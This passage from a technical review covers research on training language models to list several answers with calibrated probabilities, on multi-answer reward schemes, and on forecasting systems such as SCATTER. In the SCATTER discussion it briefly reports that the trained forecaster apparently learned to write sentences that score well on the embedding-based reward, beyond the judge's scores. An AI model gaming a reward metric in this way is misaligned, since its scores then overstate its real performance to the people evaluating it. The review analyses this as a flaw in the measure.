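| HotPotQA | Three samples | 0.17 | 0.59 | 1,466 | 0.19 |
| HotPotQA | Prompted for a list | 0.23 | 1.00 | 551 | 0.17 |
| HotPotQA | Trained on lists | 0.27 | 1.00 | 544 | 0.19 |
| MBPP | Three samples | 0.98 | 2.09 | 512 | 0.29 |
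| MBPP | Prompted for a list | 0.95 | 1.93 | 695 | 0.35 |
| MBPP | Trained on lists | 1.35 | 2.98 | 235 | 0.49 |

On the first two tests, prompting alone produced different answers and nearly all the reduction in tokens. Training mainly made the additional answers more likely to be correct. Training mattered more for the models that also wrote confidences. On DDXPlus, the single-answer RLCR model scored 0.49 for coverage when asked for a list, below the 0.65 it reached with three separate samples. Multi-answer RLCR scored 0.77.

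Giving the single-answer model more samples didn't close the gap. Puri and colleagues drew 30 diagnoses per patient from each RLVR model, taking 30 separate samples from the single-answer model and ten lists of three from the model trained on lists. The lists contained about eight different diagnoses on average, compared with about four in the separate samples, and also included more correct ones. Single-answer training tends to narrow a model's range of answers in this way, and training on lists seems to reduce the effect.

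The absolute figures for DDXPlus are hard to interpret. For the single-answer model, top-1 accuracy is the accuracy of one randomly chosen sample out of three, so it should equal the share of samples that are correct, but the two figures are 0.50 and 0.62. Coverage and top-1 accuracy must be based on different standards of correctness, perhaps because several diagnoses count as plausible while only one is the patient's actual illness. The ranking of the methods on each measure is still meaningful, but 0.79 and 0.42 are not directly comparable.

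MBPP shows the largest gains but gives the least evidence about keeping alternatives open. The single-answer model was a weak baseline there, since even the untrained Qwen3-8B reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.34 when prompted for a list. And "distinct" means only that two programs have different syntax trees, the structures a computer builds when it parses code. One of the paper's examples checks whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of its three "diverse" programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths. They differ only in which intermediate result they store in a variable, so they count as one answer by the standard for branches.

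### The price of a list

On DDXPlus, training on lists lowered top-1 accuracy, and the drop was larger under RLCR (from 0.55 to 0.43) than under RLVR. The list format probably explains much of this. The single-answer RLVR model's accuracy fell just as far when it was only prompted for a list, and the single-answer RLCR model's fell to 0.32. For list-trained models, top-1 accuracy counts only the first answer, and the reward doesn't favour putting the best answer first. A doctor deciding which tests to order may well accept lower top-1 accuracy in exchange for a list, but someone who reads only the first answer is more likely to get a wrong one.

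Multi-answer RLCR's confidences were well calibrated on DDXPlus, where its first answer had a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for single-answer RLCR. On MBPP, its error was lower than single-answer RLCR's (0.37 compared with 0.53) but still high. On HotPotQA, its error was higher, at 0.31 compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR.

Puri and colleagues traced the HotPotQA failure to the model's habit of making its three confidences add up to 1. The list contained the correct answer only about 27% of the time, so the confidences should have added up to about 0.27 on average. On most questions, a calibrated model would have left more than half of the probability unassigned. Reinforcement learning can in principle correct this habit, but only if the model sometimes writes a list with a low total that training can reward. Puri and colleagues found that exploration during training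 didn't overcome the habit.

The reward also gives the model only a weak incentive to state accurate probabilities. Suppose each of the three answers has a 9% chance of being correct. Stating 0.33 for each instead of 0.09 lowers the expected reward by about 0.06, while a single correct answer adds a full point. The formatting rule doesn't discourage this, because it penalises probabilities only when they total more than 1.

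These results are limited to one model with 8 billion parameters and three tests with answer keys. Sets of future events have no answer key when the forecast is made. The model also writes its answers one after another, so it can't generate them in parallel the way it could generate separate samples.

### A place for the remaining probability

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, offer a natural fix for the HotPotQA problem. They ask the model for every possible answer with a probability, require the probabilities to add up to 1, and include "None of the above" as an option for open questions. A model with three weak guesses can then give each 9% and assign the remaining 73% to "None of the above", so its habit of making probabilities add up to 1 does no harm.

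The prompt helped even without training. GPT-4.1's calibration error on open questions fell from 0.277, when it gave one answer and one confidence, to 0.100, while its accuracy barely changed (67.2% and 66.9%). Qwen3-4B-Instruct's error fell from 0.630 to 0.331, but it was still badly overconfident. When Wang and colleagues removed the "None of the above" option, the smaller model's error rose to 0.501. When they kept that option but no longer required the probabilities to add up to 1, the error was 0.435.

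They then trained models with the RLCR reward plus a flat penalty that gives −1 to any reply whose probabilities don't add up to 1. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the final calibration error on open questions was 0.093, compared with 0.254 for ordinary RLCR, and accuracy was about the same. One of the two open-question datasets was a version of HotPotQA without any supporting paragraphs, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Puri and colleagues.

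However, the RLCR reward scores only the final answer, which here is the one with the highest probability. If the model gives appendicitis 50%, it gets the same reward whether it splits the rest 40/10 or 10/40 between a kidney stone and a pulled muscle. The published calibration figures also cover only the top answer. They show that writing out the alternatives makes the model's confidence in that answer better calibrated, but they are little evidence of whether the alternatives' own probabilities are accurate. Multi-answer RLCR scores every probability in the list but has no entry for "something else". An obvious next experiment would be to combine the two methods, scoring every probability in a list that includes that entry.

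Asking for several answers can also lower accuracy. On olympiad maths problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right 73.4% of the time when asked for one answer with a confidence, and 67.0% when asked for a distribution over answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a derivation leads step by step to a single result, which leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Training removed the deficit, raising accuracy with the distribution prompt to 74.0%.

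### Tokens that start different lines of reasoning

A model can also keep alternatives separate by starting its reasoning in different ways. Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*, set aside six special tokens, any of which can start the model's reasoning. Their method, set-supervised fine-tuning, is meant to make each token lead to a recognisably different approach.

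The training data had four worked solutions, drawn from several larger models, for each of 1,000 questions. When tokens are assigned to solutions at random, ordinary fine-tuning tends to blend the approaches until the choice of token hardly affects the model's solution. Jia and colleagues instead match tokens to solutions using the model's current predictions. At each step, they compute the model's loss on every solution after every token, then train on the pairing with the lowest total loss, using each token at most once per question.

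Suppose there are two tokens and two solutions, with these losses:

| | Algebraic solution | Geometric solution |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Token 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Pairing token 1 with algebra and token 2 with geometry gives a total loss of 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6. The opposite pairing gives 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3, so training uses that one. This makes token 1 better at predicting geometric solutions and token 2 better at predicting algebraic ones. Similar questions then tend to get the same pairing, and a slight initial difference between the tokens grows until each specializes in one kind of solution.

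With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a hard maths contest, to 58.1%, from 52.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions. A majority vote over 32 samples got 86.7% against 76.7%, though that is a difference of three problems out of 30. The matching step made the tokens behave differently. When Jia and colleagues paired tokens and solutions at random, every token gave about 55% accuracy and similar lengths of reasoning. With the best pairing, four of the tokens reached at least 59%, with clearly different lengths, and the other two led to shorter and weaker reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, though, random pairing did slightly better for single answers (62.3% against 60.4%).

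A short round of reinforcement learning can then teach the model which token to pick for a given question. It updates only the probabilities of the six tokens, not the reasoning that follows them, so the model keeps its separate approaches. With this training, single-sample accuracy on the contest reached 58.8%, and the accuracy of a six-way vote rose from 73.9% to 78.5%.

These tokens distinguish methods of solving a question rather than outcomes. *Diverse reasoning traces teach LLMs to make better decisions*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that the different solutions to a question all reach the same answer. The model learns a probability for each token, but that probability reflects how useful an approach is likely to be, not how likely a future is. In principle, the same matching could assign different outcomes to different tokens, with a separate step to estimate the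 outcomes' probabilities. Jia and colleagues didn't test this.

### Do written probabilities match the model's own answers?

The probability a model writes for an answer can match how often that answer proves correct or how often the model gives it when sampled. RLCR and its multi-answer version train only for the first kind of match. Puri and colleagues describe their lists as distributions over answers, but they check the confidences against the answer key, not the model's own samples.

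Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the distribution a model writes down is often far from the one its samples follow. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. They measured the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Over five tasks, the samples were 0.52 away from the requested distribution on average. When asked to write the distribution down, the model came within 0.03.

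That second figure is less impressive because the prompt already contained the distribution. In a fairer test, GPT-4o predicted how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. The distributions it wrote were 0.22 away from the real results, compared with 0.46 for those made by pooling its answers as 100 simulated respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that written distributions are usually closer to human data than sampled ones. The main exception was models trained specifically on human behaviour, such as Centaur-70B, which ranked second on sampled distributions and last on written ones.

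The later stages of training make the sampling worse. Jang and colleagues measured this in OLMo-2, a family of models whose intermediate versions are public. The average distance between the requested and sampled distributions was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 0.442 after RLVR. The amount of training alone does not explain the decline, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly without instructions, sampled slightly better than the original.

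Small models can get both wrong. When Arabi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct list several outcomes with probabilities, its answers were typically 0.71 away from the distributions described in the prompt.

All these tests compare a model with an outside distribution. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked whether a model can describe the distribution of its own answers. They sampled 50 answers to a question and had the model write a single summary of everything it might say. Then they hid one word in a fresh answer and had a second model guess it, using either the summary or the 50 samples. If the summary is faithful, both should lead to the same guesses. On this measure, even advanced reasoning models of the time did poorly when describing their answer distributions directly, but models did produce faithful summaries when they could first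 read a set of their own sampled answers. That method requires drawing many samples, which multi-answer training is meant to avoid.

The confidence numbers that models write are also coarse. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that models use only a handful of values, even after RLCR, so many right and wrong answers share the same number. They instead reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate confidence from the relative probabilities the model assigns to them. This gives a continuous scale, but only for a single answer.

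Training can also close the gap by changing how the model samples. Arabi and colleagues reward each sampled answer with twice the difference between its target probability and its share of the other samples. Suppose a coin should land heads 30% of the time, but 60% of the other samples are heads. A heads sample gets 2 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.6 and a tails sample gets 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = +0.6, so the model shifts towards tails until the shares match the target probabilities.

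After about an hour on one graphics processor, this removed 79% of the small model's error on most of the distributions in its training set, but only 36% on families of distributions it had never seen. In a separate run on opinion surveys and draws from urns, the error fell by 56% to 69% on prompts where the model had to infer the probabilities from context. The method needs a known target distribution during training, which uncertain events usually lack.

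A mismatch between the two distributions may not matter much for forecasting. If a model always answers A in the 70/30 class, its best forecast is still "A 70%, B 30%", even though those numbers don't match its own samples. Writing "A 100%" would match the samples but be wrong in three cases out of ten. The mismatch matters more when someone estimates uncertainty by counting repeated samples, because the counts can imply far more certainty than the probabilities the same model would write down.

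## Training a forecaster to list different possible events

Puri and colleagues could check every listed diagnosis against an answer key, but forecasts about next week's news can only be checked later, and only against the events that happened. Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to list several possible events despite this limit in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*. In their method, SCATTER, a model reads the background to a news story and writes ten short hypotheses about what will happen next. The researchers train the model with GRPO, rewarding lists that resemble the real events and contain hypotheses that differ from one another.

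### Where the questions come from

The training questions come from *OpenForecast*, a dataset that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built by having language models turn Wikipedia articles and news reports into dated timelines of 43,417 stories from 1950 to 2024. SCATTER uses the short-term questions, in which a model is given a story's background up to some date and has to predict what will happen on that date. The answer is every event the timeline records for that day.

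One example question is what will happen on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Two answers are correct, since Ukraine's parliament declared a 30-day state of emergency and Russia began to evacuate its embassy in Kyiv. Both events belong to the same future, so a model that learns to predict both learns to describe that future more fully rather than to describe two rival futures.

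Chang and colleagues also tested their models on *OpenEP* (Guan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) to see whether the training carried over to questions from another source. *OpenEP* contains questions about each day's leading news stories, with answers taken from news published over the following 15 days. The questions cover seven aspects of a story, such as its outcome, its impact and how people respond to it. Chang and colleagues left out questions about time and place and tested on 90 others.

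### Rewarding likeness and variety

SCATTER compares sentences with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when the embedding model treats the sentences as alike and close to 0 when it treats them as unrelated. The validity of a hypothesis, qᵢ, is its similarity to the closest recorded event. The validity reward is the average over the M hypotheses in a list (here M is 10):

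V = (1/M) Σ qᵢ.

If the reward is only the average validity of the ten hypotheses, the model does best by filling all ten places with the one it expects to score highest. RLVR narrows a model's answers through much the same incentive.

A within-list reward therefore pays for differences between the hypotheses in a list. It averages over all pairs:

W = 2/(M(M − 1)) Σ (1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)) √(qᵢqⱼ).

A between-list reward compares the list with the others that the model sampled for the same question (GRPO drew five lists at a time). For each hypothesis, it finds the most similar one in another list and measures how far apart they are:

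A = √V × average over the other lists of Σ wᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)).

Here h′ⱼ are the other list's hypotheses, and the weight wᵢ is a hypothesis's share of its own list's total validity. A list gets a higher reward if it contains ideas that the other lists lack. The full reward is V + W + A.

Both variety rewards depend on validity because variety alone is too easy to produce. Suppose a list has two hypotheses, the first has a validity of 0.8, and the model has three candidates for the second. The table leaves out the between-list reward.

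| Second hypothesis | Its validity | Similarity to the first | V | W | V + W | V + W if W ignored validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the first | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Related but different | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Off the subject | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.35 |

If W ignored validity, the model would earn most by changing the subject. With the weighting, the related but different hypothesis earns the most.

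However, validity measures how closely a hypothesis resembles what happened, not how plausible it was. If a ceasefire had a 40% chance but the fighting continued, a hypothesis that predicted the ceasefire counts as valid only to the extent that its wording resembles the events that occurred.

### More hits over sixteen lists, fewer in one

Chang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 lists of hypotheses from GPT-4o-mini, in which they had replaced the hypotheses most similar to real events with reworded versions of those events. They then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 OpenForecast questions. The plain GRPO comparison had the same two stages but used only the validity reward. The 456 OpenForecast test questions concern events in 2024, after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

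Each model wrote 16 lists per question. Pass@1 is the share of questions for which a single list of ten contains at least one recorded event, according to a judge model, GPT-5 mini. Pass@16 applies the same test to all 16 lists, or 160 hypotheses. ValidRatio@16 is the percentage of those 160 that are relevant and don't repeat an earlier hypothesis, as measured by embedding similarity. These are the results for Qwen on OpenForecast, in per cent:

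| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | ValidRatio@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 25.88 | 5.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.51 | 23.68 | 7.10 |
| Plain GRPO | 11.84 | 25.66 | 0.87 |
| SCATTER | 8.55 | 30.26 | 9.14 |

Plain GRPO shows clear mode collapse. Its 160 hypotheses contain only one or two distinct relevant ones by this count, against about 15 for SCATTER. Chang and colleagues describe plain GRPO's lists as repetitive and often linguistically broken. But a single list from plain GRPO is more likely to contain a real event than one from SCATTER. SCATTER does better across many lists, where it got 20 more of the 456 questions right than the untrained model.

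The pattern was similar for Llama on OpenForecast, where Pass@16 was 21.71% without training, 28.29% with plain GRPO and 31.36% with SCATTER. On 335 harder questions, which GPT-4o-mini had missed in every round, Qwen's Pass@16 was 10.75% without training, 17.01% with plain GRPO and 22.39% with SCATTER.

### Weaker results on OpenEP

The gains carried over poorly to the other dataset. These are the OpenEP results, in per cent:

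| Training | Qwen Pass@1 | Qwen Pass@16 | Llama Pass@1 | Llama Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.00 | 32.22 | 18.26 | 33.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.00 | 20.00 | 6.81 | 25.56 |
| Plain GRPO | 5.49 | 13.33 | 2.85 | 5.56 |
| SCATTER | 9.65 | 35.56 | 7.36 | 25.56 |

Llama's Pass@16 fell from 33.33% to 25.56%, or seven fewer questions out of 90. Qwen's rose by three questions, which could easily be chance. Both models became much less likely to include a real event in a single list.

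Chang and colleagues suggest that Llama is especially sensitive to the noise from exploration in reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning had already lowered its Pass@16 to 25.56% before any reinforcement learning, and SCATTER left it at that level. The 3,000 example lists therefore seem a more likely cause of the drop than the variety rewards. For Qwen, SCATTER more than recovered the Pass@16 lost in fine-tuning and regained about half of the lost Pass@1. Plain GRPO lowered Pass@16 in both models.

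### What each reward contributes

Chang and colleagues retrained Qwen with parts of the reward missing. The figures are again percentages.

| Reward | OpenForecast Pass@16 | OpenForecast ValidRatio@16 | OpenEP Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCATTER | 30.26 | 9.14 | 35.56 |
| No between-list reward | 33.11 | 4.74 | 33.33 |
| No within-list reward | 33.11 | 4.19 | 32.22 |
| Variety not weighted by validity | 19.30 | 17.77 | 11.11 |

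The last row supports the argument for the weighting. Without the weighting, the model wrote nearly twice as many distinct hypotheses but matched real events less often than the untrained model.

The case for using both variety rewards is weaker. Removing either one halved the number of distinct hypotheses but raised Pass@16 on OpenForecast by about 13 questions. Chang and colleagues call the higher score without the between-list reward deceptive, because the lists were less varied and the model did slightly worse on OpenEP. But the difference on OpenEP was only two questions. One variety reward may be enough to find the recorded events, and the other may mainly add hypotheses that match none of them.

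### One list of ten

One question in OpenEP, dated 5 July 2024, is what developments to expect in the talks between the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and Vladimir Putin about Ukraine. The background provided is that Orbán has just visited Kyiv, where he proposed a ceasefire, and will soon meet Putin. The recorded answers are that Orbán met Putin, that he said Europe's "war policy" was hurting its people and economy, and that the meeting was an unsanctioned attempt to resolve the conflict.

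None of SCATTER's ten hypotheses mentions Putin. They include a second summit between Orbán and Volodymyr Zelensky in Berlin, a third in Brussels, a news conference in Budapest, an EU vote to extend sanctions, and a shift in Hungarian public opinion. At least four mostly repeat the background. In one of these, Hungary takes over the presidency of the EU Council on 5 July, although the background already describes this as a recent event.

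The untrained Qwen model named Putin in five of its ten hypotheses, but some of those were far-fetched, such as an offer of Russian military assistance to Kyiv. GPT-4o-mini, also without special training, mentioned Putin or Russia in all ten. This example shows that a list can be varied without addressing the question, though it can't show how common such failures are. Repeating the background may also be rewarded in training, since the background tends to share names and subjects with the events that follow.

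Most of SCATTER's ten hypotheses could come true together. The news conference, the sanctions vote and the Brussels summit, for example, could all be details of one branch. Separate branches for this question might include a meeting that produces a joint proposal, a meeting that produces nothing, and a cancelled trip. SCATTER's reward has no term for whether two hypotheses exclude each other.

### What the similarity scores measure

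Embedding similarity may be a poor way to tell whether two futures differ, because sentences with opposite meanings can have high similarity. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports a test of another embedding model in which a sentence had a similarity of 0.82 to its paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. If SCATTER's embedding model behaves in the same way, "parliament passes the bill" and "parliament does not pass the bill" would count as near-duplicates, and the one that proves false would also get a high validity score.

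The embedding scores also improved far more than the judge's scores. SoftPass@16 counts a question as a success if any of the 160 hypotheses has a similarity above 0.8 to a recorded event. On OpenForecast, SCATTER raised Qwen's SoftPass@16 from 20.61% to 41.89%, while the judge's Pass@16 rose by only 4.4 points. For Llama on OpenEP, SoftPass@16 rose from 18.89% to 36.67% while Pass@16 fell. The reward uses the same embedding model as SoftPass@16, so the forecaster probably learned partly to write sentences that score well on that measure.

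Chang and colleagues repeated the count with two other embedding models, and SCATTER still led plain GRPO with both. However, the number of distinct hypotheses varied widely. Of SCATTER's 160 hypotheses for each OpenForecast question, about 15 were distinct with the original embedding model, compared with about 45 and about 5 with the other two. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 also reduces the original count from 15 to between three and four. A looser test of relevance could only raise the count, so the threshold must mainly determine how alike two hypotheses can be before one counts as a repeat. The experiment shows that SCATTER's lists are more varied than plain GRPO's, but not how many different futures they contain.

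The judge may also be unreliable. Plain GRPO's Pass@16 on OpenForecast was more than twice its Pass@1. The two should have been about equal if its output had really narrowed to one or two ideas per question, so either the similarity count misses real differences or the judge is inconsistent. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a smaller language model as a judge, it sometimes accepted plausible predictions that no source supported. If a judge wrongly accepted just one list in 100, independently each time, about 15% of questions with no real hit would pass after 16 lists. Such mistakes affect every model in the comparison, but they could favour varied lists, which give the judge a wider range of sentences to accept by mistake.

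A further trial with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar gains on OpenForecast, but Chang and colleagues report only embedding measures for it.

### A list without probabilities

SCATTER's hypotheses don't come with probabilities, and counting how often a hypothesis appears isn't a substitute, because the count depends on wording as well as likelihood. Suppose outcome A has a 70% chance and outcome B has 30%, and each hypothesis states one of them. If only the validity and within-list rewards are considered, the best list of ten has six As when the sentences stating A and B have a similarity of 0.64, and eight when their similarity is 0.1.

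This limits what anyone can do with the list. The organiser couldn't decide whether to pay for both bookings just from seeing rain on the list. Chang and colleagues present their method as an aid to risk management and policy, but they didn't test whether its lists helped anyone make better decisions.

### Learning from one history

Some of these faults have obvious remedies, such as a better measure of similarity or a probability for each hypothesis. A harder problem is that only one future happens, so news records can show whether a listed event occurred, but not whether an event that didn't occur had been a serious possibility.

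Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a question from December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and bring it back from orbit by the following June. In their simplified model, an early test comes first. The test goes well with probability π, the launch succeeds with probability β after a good test and α after a bad one, and the chance of success as seen from December is

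πβ + (1 − π)α.

If π is 0.6, β is 0.9 and α is 0.3, the overall probability is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. But the record will contain only one test result and one launch result, so the label for the whole question will be 1 or 0. If the test goes well, nobody learns what would have happened after a bad one, so there is no data on α.

A forecaster can still learn good probabilities by answering many questions. If a model can't tell 100 questions apart and 70 of them turn out "yes", it gets its best Brier score by saying 70% for each. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, notes that a proper scoring rule can be computed from the forecast and the outcome, without the hidden probability.

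Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about real events. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 and lowered its calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. Training with the logarithmic score lowered the calibration error further, to 0.043.

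But good scores over many questions don't show that any particular event that didn't happen was plausible. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Both worlds produce the same kind of weather records, so we can't tell them apart however much outcome data we collect. If a Saturday with a 50% forecast turns out dry, the records can't show whether rain was ever possible that day.

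*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) points out that calibrated forecasts predict how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones. *On Individual Risk* (2014) likewise judges a forecaster's probabilities against outcomes, without assuming that "true probabilities" exist. On this view, the useful test is whether the forecaster's probabilities match outcomes across a large group of similar branches, and it may be a mistake to ask for the true probability of an unrealised branch.

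Data can also show that one forecaster is better than another. Roth and colleagues prove that when two models disagree substantially on many cases, they predict different averages for some large group of cases. The actual average for that group must then differ from at least one model's prediction, and correcting that model makes it more accurate.

SCATTER benefits somewhat from training on many questions. Across 10,000 questions, some protests end in concessions and others in a crackdown, so a model can learn to list both. But on each question, an event that nearly happened still earns no more reward than an impossible one, unless it more closely resembles the recorded events.

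People have proposed other ways to label the futures that didn't happen:

- **Market prices.** Lee and colleagues suggest training partly on prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A price gives some probability to the outcome that doesn't occur, and is probably a better label than the outcome itself when there are few similar events to learn from. But a model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market, and many questions have no market.
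- **Invented histories.** They also propose writing fictional news articles in which a past event turned out the other way, mainly to stop models from relying on memory. A model's own forecast would determine how often to use the invented version, so the labels could be no better than that forecast.
- **Ratings of plausibility.** Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how reasonable each prediction was, along with qualities such as completeness and relevance. In a check on 50 predictions, its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.45 with those of human experts. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model shares the experts' judgement.

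Testing branches in groups avoids relying on anyone's judgement of a single case. If a model gives a 20% chance to each of 200 different hypotheses, such as "the ceasefire collapses within a month", about 40 of them should come true. The hypotheses would need probabilities, deadlines and clear conditions for counting as true, and SCATTER's training rewards none of these.

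## Forecasting systems that update a probability and pool several runs

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster-8B, a forecaster built on Qwen3-8B, on questions that each have one short, definite answer, unlike SCATTER's questions. The model gives one answer to each question and the probability that that answer is right.

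### OpenForecaster-8B: one guess and its probability

Chandak and colleagues started with about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article. Another rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer, picked the best of the rest and rewrote any that revealed the answer. This left 52,183 of the roughly 745,000 questions. One question made this way asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). Nearly two thirds of the training answers are names of people or places.

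Most of the precautions deal with leakage, where the model gets information from after the forecast date. Over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer before the rewriting step, and training on unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster. Search engines can also leak later information because websites update old articles. The researchers therefore gave the model passages from fixed monthly news archives, using only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. The training questions stop in April 2025, when Qwen3 came out. The 302 test questions run from May to August 2025 and come from five other news outlets.

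The reward is

R = 2c − (q − c)²,

which is the RLCR reward with an extra point for a correct answer (c is 1 or 0, and q is the stated probability). Under RLCR, a 5% guess earns only 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, hardly better than giving up. With that reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. The extra point raises the value of a 5% guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples. The model still does best by stating its true chance of being right.

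In a smaller experiment with 20,000 news questions, training raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and the Brier score from −0.009 to 0.086. Higher is better on this version of the Brier score, and a forecaster who always states a probability of 0 scores 0. On the test questions, the full model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size, though several larger models were more accurate. Its calibration also improved on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

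Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities for related events were consistent. Inconsistencies fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, but its detailed results show the smaller figures.) However, inconsistencies between the probabilities of an event and its negation, which should add up to 1, rose by 46% and 37%. This is a bad sign for a model that would have to divide probability among many branches.

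The scoring assigns probability 0 to every answer except the model's guess. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster may have several guesses and should ideally report them all, but leave this to future work.

### Revising a written belief after each search

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which records more of the uncertainty without training the model. It searches the web to answer yes-or-no questions and maintains a written belief state with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and a list of open questions.

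At each step, the language model reads the record so far, rewrites the belief state and chooses an action, such as running a search or checking a data source. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model submits a forecast, after ten steps at most. Murphy runs this process five times and averages the forecasts.

One of his examples asks whether the website WorldAtlas would display "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the probability started at 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 0.65 when the model found the US president's order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches were inconclusive. At the last step, the model considered that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which people have to redraw by hand, and submitted 0.28. The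 site didn't make the change in time. In the other four runs, the model didn't consider the fixed images, and the average of all five forecasts was 0.57.

To test the belief state, Murphy removed it and left the rest of the loop unchanged. He used 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms, and half are dataset questions, generated from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The scores below use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

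| Model | Without the belief state | Change with it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The belief state helped both Gemini models, mostly on market questions, but didn't help GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why. The belief state also made the Gemini models' five runs agree more. The typical spread of their market forecasts fell from about 0.10 to 0.03, which leaves less for averaging to correct.

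In a separate trial, Murphy deleted the older history and kept only the latest belief state and search result. This scored 75.1, compared with 72.7 for the full history, but the difference could be chance because only 92 questions were usable. The trial showed no sign that the short summary lost anything important.

The system is only loosely "Bayesian", because the model writes down each new probability without calculating it by Bayes' rule. Murphy compared this with a version that does apply the rule, as in the barometer example. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the new evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not, and a formula turned the two ratings into an update. The best variant of this approach scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the written updates and 63.1 for the starting forecasts. Murphy had tuned the formula on the same 80 questions,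 which should have raised its score. The ratings may be a poor substitute for real likelihoods.

The full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.3 on the 400 questions, while a simple baseline that used market prices and historical frequencies scored 69.9. None of the three outside systems beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. All the questions had already resolved, and a check found later information in about 1.5% of the search results that passed the filters.

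### Reconciling forecasts that disagree

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents separately research a yes-or-no question. A supervisor, also a language model, reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs its own searches to settle them. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The system uses the new forecast if that rating is "high" and the average of the ten agents' forecasts otherwise.

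The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling. Alur and colleagues found that language models stay too close to 50%, so they raise the odds of the forecast to the power √3, or about 1.73:

corrected odds = (p / (1 − p))^1.73.

The correction raises the odds of a 0.6 forecast from 1.5 to about 2.02, which is a probability of 0.67. A forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.92, and 0.5 doesn't change. The correction makes a forecast worse when it is on the wrong side of 50%. For example, the correction would have moved the WorldAtlas average from 0.57 to 0.62, further from the truth.

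These are the Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions, where lower is better:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
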